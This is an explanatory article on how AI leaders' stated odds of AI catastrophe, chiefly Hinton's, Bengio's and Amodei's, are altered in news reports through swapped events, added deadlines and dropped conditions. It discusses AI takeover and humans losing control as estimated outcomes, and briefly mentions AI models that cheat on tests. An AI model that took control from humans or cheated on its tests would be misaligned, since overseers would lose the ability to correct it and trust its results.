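# How AI leaders' stated odds of human extinction change in news reports

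## What does a stated chance of AI catastrophe contain, and what can be lost from it?

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes an existential catastrophe. "Doom" has no agreed definition. Some speakers mean human extinction, while others also count loss of control, in which humans permanently lose the ability to direct or stop AI systems, whether or not everyone dies. People who have given a number include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop the neural networks behind current AI; Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; and Elon Musk. News organisations usually report these estimates in fewer words than the speaker used, and this sometimes changes the meaning.

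The earliest known use of the term is in a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning and probability. Tyler complained that people had "so consistently overestimated" p(doom) and suggested that some of them wanted attention. His comment was about the end of the world in general and did not mention AI. By 2021 AI safety researchers were using the abbreviation in their debates, though it is unclear whether they took it from Tyler or came up with it independently. The term became widely used in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, began to warn the public about AI.

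The general public first heard the term in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described a panic among millions of people who had just discovered that AI researchers "routinely debate and calculate the risk of human extinction". The next line gave odds of "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher", but for "the possibility of AI catastrophe". A reader would naturally take those as odds of extinction, but many of the people who gave them were not estimating the chance of extinction.

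### Why the number has no fixed meaning

Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, listed several things a speaker might mean by a chance of catastrophe: that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or that we die shortly after someone builds either artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans at most intellectual work) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking). He estimated that there were about ten more. One person can assign very different probabilities to each of these. Two people who disagree about the total may also disagree about separate questions, such as whether language models can lead to AGI or how hard it will be to align a superintelligence with its makers' goals.

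A reader of King's essay gave an example of how different definitions of doom can make people seem to disagree when they don't. Alice and Bob both think it very likely that AI will disempower humanity without killing everyone. Alice counts disempowerment as doom and puts the chance of doom at 90%. Bob does not, so he says 5%, and Alice concludes that Bob thinks disempowerment unlikely. Bob's usage is closer to ordinary English, while Alice's fits the technical literature, where Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which can happen without extinction. *Taboo P(doom)*, another LessWrong post, argues for separate figures because extinction and disempowerment plausibly need different measures to prevent them, and a person's starting estimates for the two should differ a good deal. One reply to that post points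 out that "the probability of doom" can also be misread as the probability that we are already doomed and can do nothing about it.

Journalists have not settled on a meaning either. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) defined p(doom) as "the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity". Fifteen months later, Scribner (2026) wrote in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* that doom "is in the eye of the beholder" and that some people include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The later definition describes actual usage better, and it means that readers cannot compare two figures until they know what each speaker meant by doom.

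### The parts of a complete statement

The event is the outcome the probability refers to, and the deadline is the date or period within which the speaker thinks it could happen. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, specified both in a 2023 questionnaire that asked about human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within the next 100 years. In conversation, people often leave the deadline out. King noted that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) to mean the chance that AI ever kills us. Fridman's figure is about 10%, and a 10% chance over all future time is a much milder claim than 10% by 2036.

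A condition is something the estimate takes as given, such as "if someone builds superintelligence". Some conditions are easy to miss because nobody states them. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* points out that the usual figure does not specify what people do about the risk. Someone might give a much lower number for a world with effective global regulation than for one with no response, and without that distinction the number looks fixed whatever people do.

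A range gives the lowest and highest values the speaker finds reasonable. A hedge is wording, such as "around", "as high as" or "my gut feeling", that limits how much readers should rely on the figure. The speaker's identity is also part of the statement, because readers judge an estimate partly by who made it.

The last and least familiar part is whether the figure is an independent impression or an all-things-considered estimate. An independent impression is what a person would estimate from their own reasoning alone, while an all-things-considered estimate also gives weight to the views of others who disagree. EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the distinction to a 2008 exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias, where Rolf Nelson regretted that no accepted term existed for an opinion formed before hearing everyone else's. Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, asked people to make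 clear which of the two they are reporting, to avoid information cascades. If each person shifts towards the crowd and then reports the shifted figure, the next person counts the same opinions again, and the group ends up more uniform and more confident than its evidence warrants. Aird's own reasoning suggested that an unrecoverable dystopia was plausibly more likely than extinction, but few people who had studied the subject agreed, so he acted on a belief somewhere between his view and theirs.

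A person's all-things-considered estimate can differ widely from their independent impression. Hinton has given 10% to 20% as his all-things-considered estimate and more than 50% as his independent impression. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a compiled list of experts' comments, gives the higher figure.

### One person, three true answers

An invented example shows how much the parts of an estimate matter. Suppose a researcher called Lund thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2035, a 40% chance that humans lose control if someone does, and a 50% chance that everyone dies if humans lose control. Multiplying these gives a 10% chance that all three happen.

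| What Lund can truthfully report | Calculation | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, if someone builds superintelligence by 2035 | (her direct estimate) | 40% |
| Superintelligence by 2035, then loss of control | 0.5 × 0.4 | 20% |
| Extinction, if someone builds superintelligence by 2035 | 0.4 × 0.5 | 20% |
| Superintelligence by 2035, then loss of control, then extinction | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 10% |

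Lund could give her p(doom) as 40%, 20% or 10% without changing her mind about anything. If she said 20%, she could mean either of two things. The year 2035 limits only when someone builds the system, and any deaths could come long afterwards.

The deadline also changes the result. If Lund thinks there is a 90% chance that someone eventually builds superintelligence, and keeps her other two figures, she would put the chance of loss of control at 36% and the chance of extinction at 18%, with no deadline. With the original deadline, if she is unsure of the 40% and would accept anything from 20% to 60%, her 10% for extinction becomes a range from 5% to 15%. If the 40% is her independent impression, and she lowers it to 20% out of respect for more optimistic colleagues, her all-things-considered figure for extinction by this route is 5%.

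### Yoshua Bengio's 20%

Real statements are less tidy than Lund's. In July 2023 Bengio told ABC News in Australia, "I got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic." ABC reported that he reached the figure from several inputs. Two of them were a 50% chance that AI would match human abilities within ten years, and odds of more than 50% that AI systems or the people using them would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale.

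Those two inputs multiply to more than 25%, which is above the figure he gave. ABC presented them as only some of the inputs, so a further step may have lowered the product, perhaps the chance that such an attack falls short of catastrophe. He may also have rounded. Either way, the figure was "around" 20% and should not be read as the result of an exact calculation.

Bengio's word for the event was "catastrophic". Three weeks earlier, his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (Bengio, 2023) had described catastrophic outcomes as part of a spectrum of harms. It had also argued that powerful AI could be catastrophically dangerous without surpassing humans on every front, since it could manipulate or pay people to act for it. So extinction is at most one of the outcomes he had in mind, and superintelligence was not a requirement. His 20% also covers people who deliberately use AI against other people.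 The decade is the time frame for the arrival of human-level AI, and the report of his inputs gives no date for the catastrophe.

The sentence "Bengio sees a 20% chance that AI wipes us out within a decade" would therefore include his name, number and decade but still misstate what happens and when.

### How a statement changes on the way to the reader

Several distinct alterations can produce a sentence like that one. Lund's invented views supply an example of each.

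| Alteration | What Lund said | What a report printed |
|---|---|---|
| Event swapped | 20% chance that we lose control | 20% chance that AI kills us all |
| Deadline dropped or moved | 10%, counting only superintelligence that arrives by 2035 | 10%, or 10% by 2030 |
| Condition dropped | 40% if someone builds superintelligence | 40% |
| Range collapsed | somewhere from 5% to 15% | 15% |
| Words turned into a number | "a real possibility" | 10% |
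| Speaker changed | Lund's estimate | her colleague's estimate |

Alterations can compound even when everyone quotes the number correctly. If a reporter takes Lund's 40% for loss of control and drops the condition, the printed figure is twice her actual 20%. If the story also replaces loss of control with extinction, the printed 40% is four times her actual 10%.

A stated chance of catastrophe usually passes through several stages. The speaker gives it in an interview, post or talk. A journalist writes the first report, and someone adds a headline, with room for perhaps ten words. Other outlets then rewrite that report without consulting the original statement. Finally, someone enters the figure in a compiled list, such as Wikipedia's table, which has a row for each person and a single cell for the number. If the first report leaves out a condition, later versions will also lack it unless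 someone goes back to the original statement.

Reporters also use lists as sources for new stories. Scribner wrote that the odds depend on whom you ask, and linked the word "depend" to a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems. For Musk's figure, he linked to a LinkedIn post by Axios co-founder Jim VandeHei about a "Behind the Curtain" column. Axios had reported in that series in 2025 that Musk put the risk "as high as 20%", but Scribner wrote "around 20%". "As high as" gives a ceiling, while "around" gives a central estimate, so someone whose range runs from 5% to 20% could accept Axios's wording but not Scribner's.

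When a news story combines several people's warnings, it is easier to change a deadline or who gave it. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened with three Anthropic researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", but Coxon had said "end of the decade" and his colleague Evan Hubinger had referred to the next decade.

### Telling distortion from fair shortening

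Every report shortens the original statement, and most omissions do no harm. A workable test is whether the speaker, or a reader who knew the full statement, would accept the short version as the same claim. "Bengio puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about one in five" passes because he would recognise the claim, even without the inputs to his estimate. "Bengio says there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone" fails because it replaces catastrophe with extinction.

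Yoshua Bengio has rejected a headline on these grounds, though it was about his feelings rather than a probability. In May 2023 the BBC ran the headline "AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work". In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio called this "a statement I never made", to the BBC or to anyone else, but acknowledged that he had tried to describe a psychological difficulty in those interviews.

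The speaker cannot be the only judge of whether a report is fair, so the informed reader serves as a check. Some speakers will disown an accurate report that embarrasses them, and others will accept an exaggeration that helps their cause. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. If that is true, some speakers would call a faithful account of their views unfair.

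Whether an omission is acceptable depends on how much the missing part changes the figure. Take Lund's "40% if someone builds superintelligence". If she thought superintelligence by 2035 was 95% likely, dropping the condition would only raise her overall estimate from 38% to 40%, which would be harmless. She actually thinks it is 50% likely, so dropping the condition doubles her estimate from 20% to 40%. A reporter can only tell whether the omission is harmless by asking her how likely she thinks the condition is.

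Precision about a stated chance of catastrophe matters more in a news report than in conversation. *In partial defence of p(doom)* makes a reasonable argument that the bare number is a quick way to find out where someone stands, since an employee of a leading AI company who says less than 1% needs a different conversation from one who says 80%. On that view, 10% and 20% tell the listener nearly the same thing, so confusing them does little harm. This works in conversation because the listener can ask what the speaker means by "doom", but a newspaper reader can't. The argument also doesn't cover reports that replace one event with another, since a person can put the chance of loss of control at 80% and the chance of extinction at 1%.

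It is hardest to judge whether a report is faithful when the original statement was incomplete. If a speaker says "maybe 20%" and names no event or deadline, a report that prints only "maybe 20%" is vague but faithful. A reporter who changes it to "a 20% chance of extinction by 2035" has added an event and a deadline that the speaker never gave.

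## What has Geoffrey Hinton said, and how was it reported?

Geoffrey Hinton has repeatedly given roughly the same odds, 10% to 20%, in interviews since June 2024. But the event they refer to has changed from AI taking over to AI killing everyone, sometimes in his own words and sometimes in an interviewer's. He has seldom named a deadline, yet one of the best-known reports of his view has "30 years" in its headline.

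### "Not inconceivable" and one in ten

In March 2023 Brook Silva-Braga of CBS asked Hinton, "what do you think the chances are of AI just wiping out humanity?", and invited him to put a number on it. Hinton answered that it was somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", and laughed. Then he said, "I think it's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." News stories soon quoted "not inconceivable", often with little context, and a reader responded by posting a transcript, *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* (2023).

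The transcript shows that Hinton declined to give a number and thought the outcome depended on people. He said that if we are sensible, we will try to develop AI so that it doesn't wipe us out, but he worried about a political system that "needs everybody to be sensible". He had just been talking about Vladimir Putin and autonomous weapons, so he may have been thinking of people misusing AI as much as of AI acting alone. The person who posted the transcript concluded that it was weak evidence of Hinton's views and that Hinton might or might not put the chance above 1%.

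The short quotation was still fair, because "not inconceivable" means only that the chance is above zero, and Hinton had refused to go further.

In 2023 Hinton put the odds at about 10%. Later stories paraphrase this as the chance of a catastrophe. In December 2024 the Guardian described it as a 10% chance of "a catastrophic outcome for humanity", in a story the Irish Examiner reprinted as *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*. The body of a Chinese column from October 2026, DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%* ("Hinton hits back at Jensen Huang: the probability of AI exterminating humanity is 10% to 20%"), also refers to "catastrophic consequences", but its summary line gives the 2023 figure as a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity. People can survive a catastrophe, so the summary made the estimate more severe without changing the number.

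### The two estimates of June 2024

In June 2024 Hinton took part in a question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. About 38 minutes into the video he said of the existential threat, "I actually think that the risk is more than 50%". He continued, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less", and gave a figure of 10% to 20%, which he said "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know". He added that humanity has a good chance of surviving.

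Hinton's own reasoning leads him to think that catastrophe is more likely than not. His all-things-considered estimate is lower by a factor of at least two and a half because he respects his colleagues' views.

A newspaper that prints 10% to 20% is reporting the estimate that Hinton chose to give in public, and he told his audience why he uses it. But readers think the figure reflects only his own reasoning, when he also took into account the opinions of more optimistic people.

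*If Anyone Builds It*, by contrast, prints only the higher figure, with a note that Hinton was "speaking on his personal estimates". The note is accurate, but it gives readers no reason to suspect that he also has a lower estimate, which he prefers.

Hinton also gave a 50% estimate that month, for AI overtaking human intelligence rather than for catastrophe. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that he saw a "50-50 chance" of this happening within 20 years. He wanted companies to spend 20% to 30% of their computing resources on studying how such an intelligence might escape human control. Within a few weeks, he had given three percentages that an inattentive reader could confuse with his odds of extinction.

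### Where "within 30 years" came from

In late December 2024, Hinton appeared on *Today*, BBC Radio 4's morning news programme. A presenter asked him whether he had changed his mind about a potential AI apocalypse and the one-in-ten chance of it happening. "Not really, 10% to 20%," he said. According to DoNews, Sajid Javid, a former British chancellor, remarked that Hinton's estimate was going up, and Hinton replied that if it had changed at all, it had risen.

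The Guardian reported that Hinton had shortened the odds of AI wiping out humanity "over next 30 years". According to the Irish Examiner's reprint, he put the chance of AI causing human extinction in the next three decades at "10% to 20%", with only the number in quotation marks. Neither extinction nor a time period appears in the exchange that reporters quoted, so both seem to be the newspaper's wording.

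"Extinction" is a defensible substitute for "apocalypse", and Hinton used equivalent words himself six months later. The 30 years are harder to explain. One possibility is that a reporter took his forecast of when AI would surpass humans and used it as the date of the disaster. Hinton did make forecasts of that kind:

| When he spoke | What he expected | Period |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023, CBS | general-purpose AI | 20 years or less, where he had once thought 20 to 50 |
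| June 2024 | AI more intelligent than people | even odds within 20 years |
| December 2024, *Today* | AI smarter than people, in the view of most experts | probably within 20 years |

Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia a következő harminc évben kiirthatja az emberiséget* (2024), a Hungarian rewrite of the Guardian story, reports the December forecast but puts 30 years in its title. All three forecasts point to 20 years, so a reporter who simply copied the date would have written 20. Perhaps someone added ten years for the AI to do its damage, but no quotation supports that. Hinton later recalled having once believed a forecast of "30 to 50 years", but he had abandoned it long before December 2024.

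The 30 years therefore did not come from his forecast, at least not directly. The best explanation is that the period was the Guardian's own paraphrase, though its basis is unknown. Only the full recording could rule out that Hinton or a presenter mentioned three decades elsewhere in the conversation.

Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a summary of a later interview, does include a timeframe for Hinton's estimate, a 20% chance of catastrophic outcomes within 20 years. If the summary follows his words closely, he was by then willing to give a timeframe himself, and it differed from the Guardian's.

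Hinton's answer on *Today*, as quoted, is compatible with a catastrophe in 2090, so the added 30 years made his claim stronger.

Other outlets then attributed the deadline to Hinton. The Consumers' Association of Penang's *‘Godfather of AI’ Demands Strict Regulations* says Hinton told the programme there was a "10% to 20%" chance of extinction in the next three decades. Macao News' *AI’s ‘godfather’ thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years has become more* (2024) used the milder "catastrophe" in its headline and kept the 30 years. Magyar Nemzet's headline, "Artificial intelligence could exterminate humanity in the next thirty years", gives the deadline but no odds. Its first sentence translates the betting phrase "shortened the odds" literally as "shortened the chance", which a Hungarian reader could easily take to mean that the danger had shrunk. ZME Science stayed closer to the broadcast,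 quoting "10% to 20%" as his answer to a question about the "potential AI apocalypse".

The claim that Hinton had shortened the odds was also doubtful. He had already given METR the 10% to 20% estimate six months earlier. He first answered the presenter "Not really", and conceded a small increase only when Javid prompted him. The Guardian compared two different events, a 10% chance of "a catastrophic outcome" and a 10% to 20% chance of extinction. Moving from the first estimate to the second would have been a much larger change than the difference in percentages, so "Not really" makes sense only if he had the same event in mind both times.

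### Taking over and wiping out

In April 2025 Hinton gave CBS another interview, and this time he said himself which event his odds referred to. TechSpot quoted him as being "in the unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk" that there is "a 10 to 20 percent chance that these things will take over", which he called "just a wild guess". The CBS News headline, *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, matched what he had said. Fortune likewise wrote that AI "could take control of humans", and reported separately that he thought artificial general intelligence could arrive in ten years or less.

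Two months later, on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, the host Steven Bartlett asked Hinton to bet on which of two friends was right: Yann LeCun, who thinks people will always stay in control of AI, or Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is sure that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Hinton called both positions extreme. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, he then says, "I often say 10 to 20% chance they'll wipe us out", and calls the figure "just gut".

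So Hinton did give 10% to 20% for extinction in a recorded statement, and a journalist who writes "wipe out humanity" isn't inventing it. But in April he had used the same range for takeover, which is a different event. On CNN in August 2026 he said people could survive by keeping power over AI, which he thought would be very difficult, or by building AIs that care more about people than about themselves. On that account people could lose control and still live, so the chance of losing control ought to be higher than the chance of extinction.

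The most likely explanation is that Hinton doesn't calculate separate odds for AI taking over and AI wiping out humanity. He seems to have one rough sense of how dangerous AI is, and he describes it in whatever words the conversation suggests. So a report that swaps "take over" for "wipe out" changes his wording without clearly changing his view. The same swap would misstate the view of a speaker who distinguishes the two.

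### A number read back to its owner

By August 2026 interviewers were quoting the figure to Hinton. On CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2026), the stand-in anchor Phil Mattingly reminded him that he had warned of a "10 to 20 percent chance that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity", and asked whether anything had moved him away from the worst case or towards it.

Hinton first said that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess" because we have never dealt with anything like this before. He then said that the idea of building AIs that care about us had made him "a little less scared" over the past year or so. He neither repeated nor withdrew his estimate of 10% to 20%.

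Four weeks later Scribner wrote in Axios that Hinton had "more recently" put the number between 10% and 20%, and linked to this interview. The article quoted the "wild guess" remark directly below, so readers learned how little weight he gave the figure. But Axios presented as new an old estimate that the anchor had read out. It also left out that Hinton was now slightly more hopeful.

The same thing happened with the Guardian interview that October. Ajker Patrika's Bengali account mentions the 10% to 20% risk of extinction "in the coming decades" as background, describing it as a warning that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had dismissed. DoNews made the figure the main point of the interview and put it in the headline as Hinton's retort to Huang. In both accounts, Hinton replies that he wasn't predicting anything, only conveying a real possibility that something very serious would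 happen. Each time an interviewer or reporter recalls the old range, another outlet can report it as Hinton's latest estimate. Readers who follow the coverage may think he has re-examined the question and reached the same answer each time.

### Newsnight, 9 September 2026

Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's *Newsnight* interviewed Hinton the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. She asked him whether the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "greater than 10%", a figure from a post by Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger.

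Hinton said the question was hard to answer because we have never created beings that may soon be smarter than us. According to NDTV, he thought it "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%. Then he said, "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me." In his next sentence, he said "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Derbyshire checked with Hinton that he did not find 10% unreasonable as the chance that AI could kill all humans. He answered "Yes", and she said, "Wow… oh my God." The programme posted this part of the exchange on X. The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire’s eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026) collected responses to the clip, many of them about her astonishment. When Derbyshire asked how AI could do it, Hinton at first said there were so many ways that it wasn't worth speculating, and gave examples only when she pressed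 him.

Hinton's only word in the posted exchange is "Yes". Her restatement left out the decade, so his "Yes" confirms the number and the event but not the deadline. He had accepted the deadline only by answering the original question without objecting to it.

The deadline greatly changes the size of the claim. If the risk were spread evenly over time, the Guardian's 10% to 20% over 30 years would be roughly 3.5% to 7% per decade, while Hinton accepted 10% for the next decade alone on *Newsnight*. Someone who read both stories could reasonably conclude that his estimate had risen sharply, even though a newspaper and a presenter had supplied the deadlines.

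NDTV Profit (2026) reported the exchange well. Its first sentence reported that Hinton said a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "did not seem an unreasonable estimate", and the story then gave Derbyshire's question. Other reports raised the number. NDTV's first sentence reported that he endorsed "more than a 10% chance", although its direct quotation further down said 10%. DoNews wrote that on *Newsnight* Hinton had put the risk "above 10%", as if he had chosen the words. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) later described his estimate as "a 10% or greater risk of catastrophic consequences", then a few paragraphs on described it as a risk of human extinction.

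The small change from 10% to "more than 10%" turns an answer that hedged in both directions into a minimum with no upper limit. The new wording is also closer to Hinton's independent impression, which was over 50% when he last gave it, so these reports overstate what he said on *Newsnight* but probably not what he believes.

The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) changed Hinton's hedge in the headline of its rewrite of a Business Insider story. The headline, *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), reads in part "a 10% probability of wiping out humanity is not alarmist talk". Hinton had said that 10% was not unreasonable and that nobody could give a sensible estimate, and on CNN he had called all such figures wild guesses. The article translates his sentence faithfully, including the part about nobody knowing, but a reader who saw only the headline would think he had vouched for the number.

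凤凰网 also credits the "more than 10%" to Coxon. It then says that the window in which "this kind of disaster" might happen has shortened, and quotes Hinton as saying that he used to think 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. Those periods closely match his forecasts of when AI will surpass people, which were 20 years or less in March 2023 and ten or less in April 2025. He was almost certainly describing the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and the rewrite, or the story it was based on, turned this into the date of the catastrophe. This mistake, made in 2026, is relevant to the puzzle of the 30 years, but the evidence doesn't show that the Guardian made the same one in 2024.

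### Autumn 2026

Hinton gave many more interviews after *Newsnight*, and he spent much of them explaining what the number was for. In NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, an account of a September interview, he put the risk of "catastrophic harm" at 10% to 20% and called the estimate a gut feeling. The outcome he was giving odds for had changed again, this time back to the 2023 wording.

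In October he gave a lecture at the Vienna University of Technology and spoke to reporters there. news.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* lists him among the researchers who speak of a 10% to 20% probability that AI could wipe out humanity. He rejected the label "doomer" and said that deniers put the probability of extinction at zero, prophets of doom put it at 99%, and "reasonable people like me" think it is significant. He explained that his figure also reflects the belief that we will probably be fine if we do the right thing.

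In that explanation, Hinton's more hopeful outcome depends on what people do, a condition missing from the percentage alone. He gave a similar condition to CBS in March 2023, when he said AI needn't wipe us out if we were sensible.

The Austrian headlines avoided the problem by leaving out the odds. News.at chose Hinton's remark that AI should first learn what good behaviour is, and Krone reported the *KI-Pionier* ("AI pioneer") as saying that superintelligence was only ten years away. Krone's headline included both the event and the timeframe, which the Chinese rewrite of *Newsnight* omitted.

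He talked to the Guardian again in early November, to coincide with a documentary. The remark that spread this time, that we might have been better off never developing AI, had no percentage. It supplied the headline of iefimerida's Greek account, *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»*. He gave two dates, neither of them a deadline for extinction. He said that within a decade we would find out whether we could manage the risks. The failure he described, according to Mediafax's Romanian account, *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI*, was a huge gap between rich and poor, mass unemployment and "a society torn apart". He also expected an event on the scale of Chernobyl by the end of 2027, such as an attack on the power supply or a week's paralysis of the financial system, and thought that we could recover from it.

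Coverage can also understate his concern. *Nobelpreisträger Geoffrey Hinton warnt vor KI-Gefahren*, a German-language page on the aggregator HeadTopics, summarises a November interview in which he ranked extinction by autonomous AI among the least urgent threats, behind cyberattacks, engineered viruses, election manipulation and mass unemployment. According to the page's introduction, he "sees no extinction". But a threat can be less urgent because it is further off, and the page also reports that he thinks AI control over humanity should be taken seriously.

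The table shows how each report compares with Hinton's own words. "Overstated" means the report would lead a reader to expect a disaster that is more likely, worse, sooner or more certain than his words support, and "understated" means the opposite.

| Date and setting | What Hinton said | Event | Deadline | Headline or report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, CBS | "not inconceivable" | AI wiping out humanity (interviewer's words) | none | News stories quoting "not inconceivable" | Fair |
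| 2023 | about 10% | a catastrophic outcome (later paraphrase) | none reported | DoNews: 10% chance of AI destroying humanity | Overstated |
| June 2024, METR | more than 50% by his own reasoning; 10% to 20% allowing for others' views | the existential threat | none | If Anyone Builds It: "more than 50 percent" alone | Overstated his considered estimate |
| December 2024, *Today* | "Not really, 10% to 20%" | an AI apocalypse (as reports describe the question) | none in the quoted exchange | Irish Examiner, reprinting the Guardian: "shortens odds", "over next 30 years" | Overstated |
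| April 2025, CBS | 10% to 20%, "just a wild guess" | AI taking over | none | CBS News: "could take control from humans" | Fair |
| June 2025, *The Diary of a CEO* | 10% to 20%, "just gut" | "wipe us out" | none | Transcript only | – |
| August 2026, CNN | such figures are "a wild guess" | wiping out humanity (anchor's words) | none | Scribner: "more recently" put it at 10%–20% | Fair on the doubt, wrong to call the figure recent |
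| September 2026, *Newsnight* | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | killing all humans (presenter's words) | a decade (presenter's) | NDTV Profit: 10% not unreasonable | Fair |
| | | | | NDTV: "more than a 10% chance" | Overstated |
| | | | | 凤凰网: "not alarmist talk" | Overstated |
| September 2026, NDTV | 10% to 20%, a gut feeling | catastrophic harm | none | NDTV Profit: headline on his dispute with Huang | Fair |
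| October 2026, the Guardian | a real possibility of something very serious | not specified | "coming decades" (in reports) | DoNews: extinction odds of 10% to 20% as a retort | Overstated |
| October 2026, Vienna | a significant probability | extinction | none | Krone: superintelligence ten years away | Fair |
| November 2026, the Guardian | we might have been better off without AI | not specified | none for extinction | iefimerida: humanity perhaps better off without AI | Fair |
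| November 2026, interview in German-language coverage | among the least urgent threats | extinction by autonomous AI | none | HeadTopics: "sees no extinction" | Understated |

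## How did Dario Amodei's "really, really badly" become a 25% chance of extinction?

Hinton once told an interviewer that his odds were for AI wiping us out, but Dario Amodei has been vaguer about what his odds cover. In 2023 he spoke of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", and in 2025 of things going "really, really badly". Most reporters quoted those words accurately but introduced the idea of extinction through what they put around them, such as a definition of p(doom), a dramatic title or other people's odds that AI kills everyone.

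### 10% to 25%, autumn 2023

The best record of Amodei's first estimate is in the notes to Newcomer's podcast episode *AI Kills Us All*, released on 17 October 2023. According to the notes, he saw a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". The episode's title is about extinction, but its host told listeners that even in Amodei's estimation AI probably wouldn't try to destroy us in our beds.

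Amodei probably gave the estimate on *The Logan Bartlett Show*, a podcast hosted by a software investor at Redpoint Ventures. AIPressRoom's *Anthropic CEO on Leaving OpenAI and Predictions for Future of AI* reproduces the episode's chapter list, which includes "Probability of AI Catastrophe" but no percentages, so it can't confirm the figure. A separate 35-second chapter, "Will AI destroy humanity?", comes almost 40 minutes earlier. Whoever edited the episode apparently treated these as two subjects, though Amodei may not have seen them that way.

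CryptoRank's *AI CEO Warns of a 25% Chance of Catastrophe*, a reprint on a cryptocurrency site, paraphrases what Amodei included in his range. The danger came partly from AI systems that malfunction or pursue the wrong goals, and partly from people, organisations or states that misuse AI, including in ways that cause conflict. So his range, like Bengio's 20%, covered harm that people do with AI as well as harm that AI does by itself. Some of that harm could fall short of extinction, since a war could ruin a civilisation and leave survivors.

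The odds of extinction depend on what share of civilisational catastrophes would kill everybody. If someone with the same 10% to 25% odds of catastrophe thought that one in five would, their odds of extinction would be 2% to 5%. If they thought four in five would, the odds would be 8% to 20%. We can't tell from Amodei's quoted words which is closer to his view.

CryptoRank's headline dropped the lower end of Amodei's range almost at once, giving 25% where the first paragraph gives 10% to 25%. A headline with 10% would have been just as accurate and would have made Amodei sound much less worried.

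CryptoRank also misreported the optimistic half of his estimate. It reported a 75% to 90% chance of realising AI's benefits in full "if AI technology develops smoothly". But that range is what remains after subtracting the chance of catastrophe, so it is already the chance that things go smoothly. The added condition makes the good outcome sound less likely than he meant, because it implies that AI might fail to deliver its full benefits even if development goes smoothly.

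### The Axios summit, 17 September 2025

Amodei gave his best-known figure on stage in Washington, where he and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark spoke with Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei. VandeHei asked him for his p(doom). Amodei replied, "I really hate that term," then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to the first report, Axios' *Amodei on AI*.

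Amodei attached no deadline or condition to the figure in the quoted answer, and didn't mention anybody dying. The two percentages add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a mediocre or mixed future. He may have been counting disappointing futures as bad ones, which would make "really, really badly" much broader than catastrophe. More likely, he was speaking loosely and hadn't divided up the possibilities.

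Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* also described Amodei's forecast, in the same conversation, that AI could push unemployment into double digits, and a discussion of models that cheat on tests. Its subheading adds national security risks. When VandeHei asked whether Anthropic feared creating a monster, Clark said the company worried about it a lot and was studying the inside of its models to learn what motivates them. None of the reports quotes Amodei on which of these dangers make up the 25%.

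Within days, readers could find the same answer attached to several events:

| Report | What the 25% refers to | What became of the 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, article | things going "really, really badly", with p(doom) defined as AI destroying humanity | "really, really well" |
| Axios, post on X | AI "ends in disaster" | omitted |
| TechRadar | a "society-ending disaster", later an "apocalypse" | "really, really well" |
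| Windows Central, headline | job losses and security risks | omitted |
| Windows Central, article | "AI dooming us all" | the chance that it won't |

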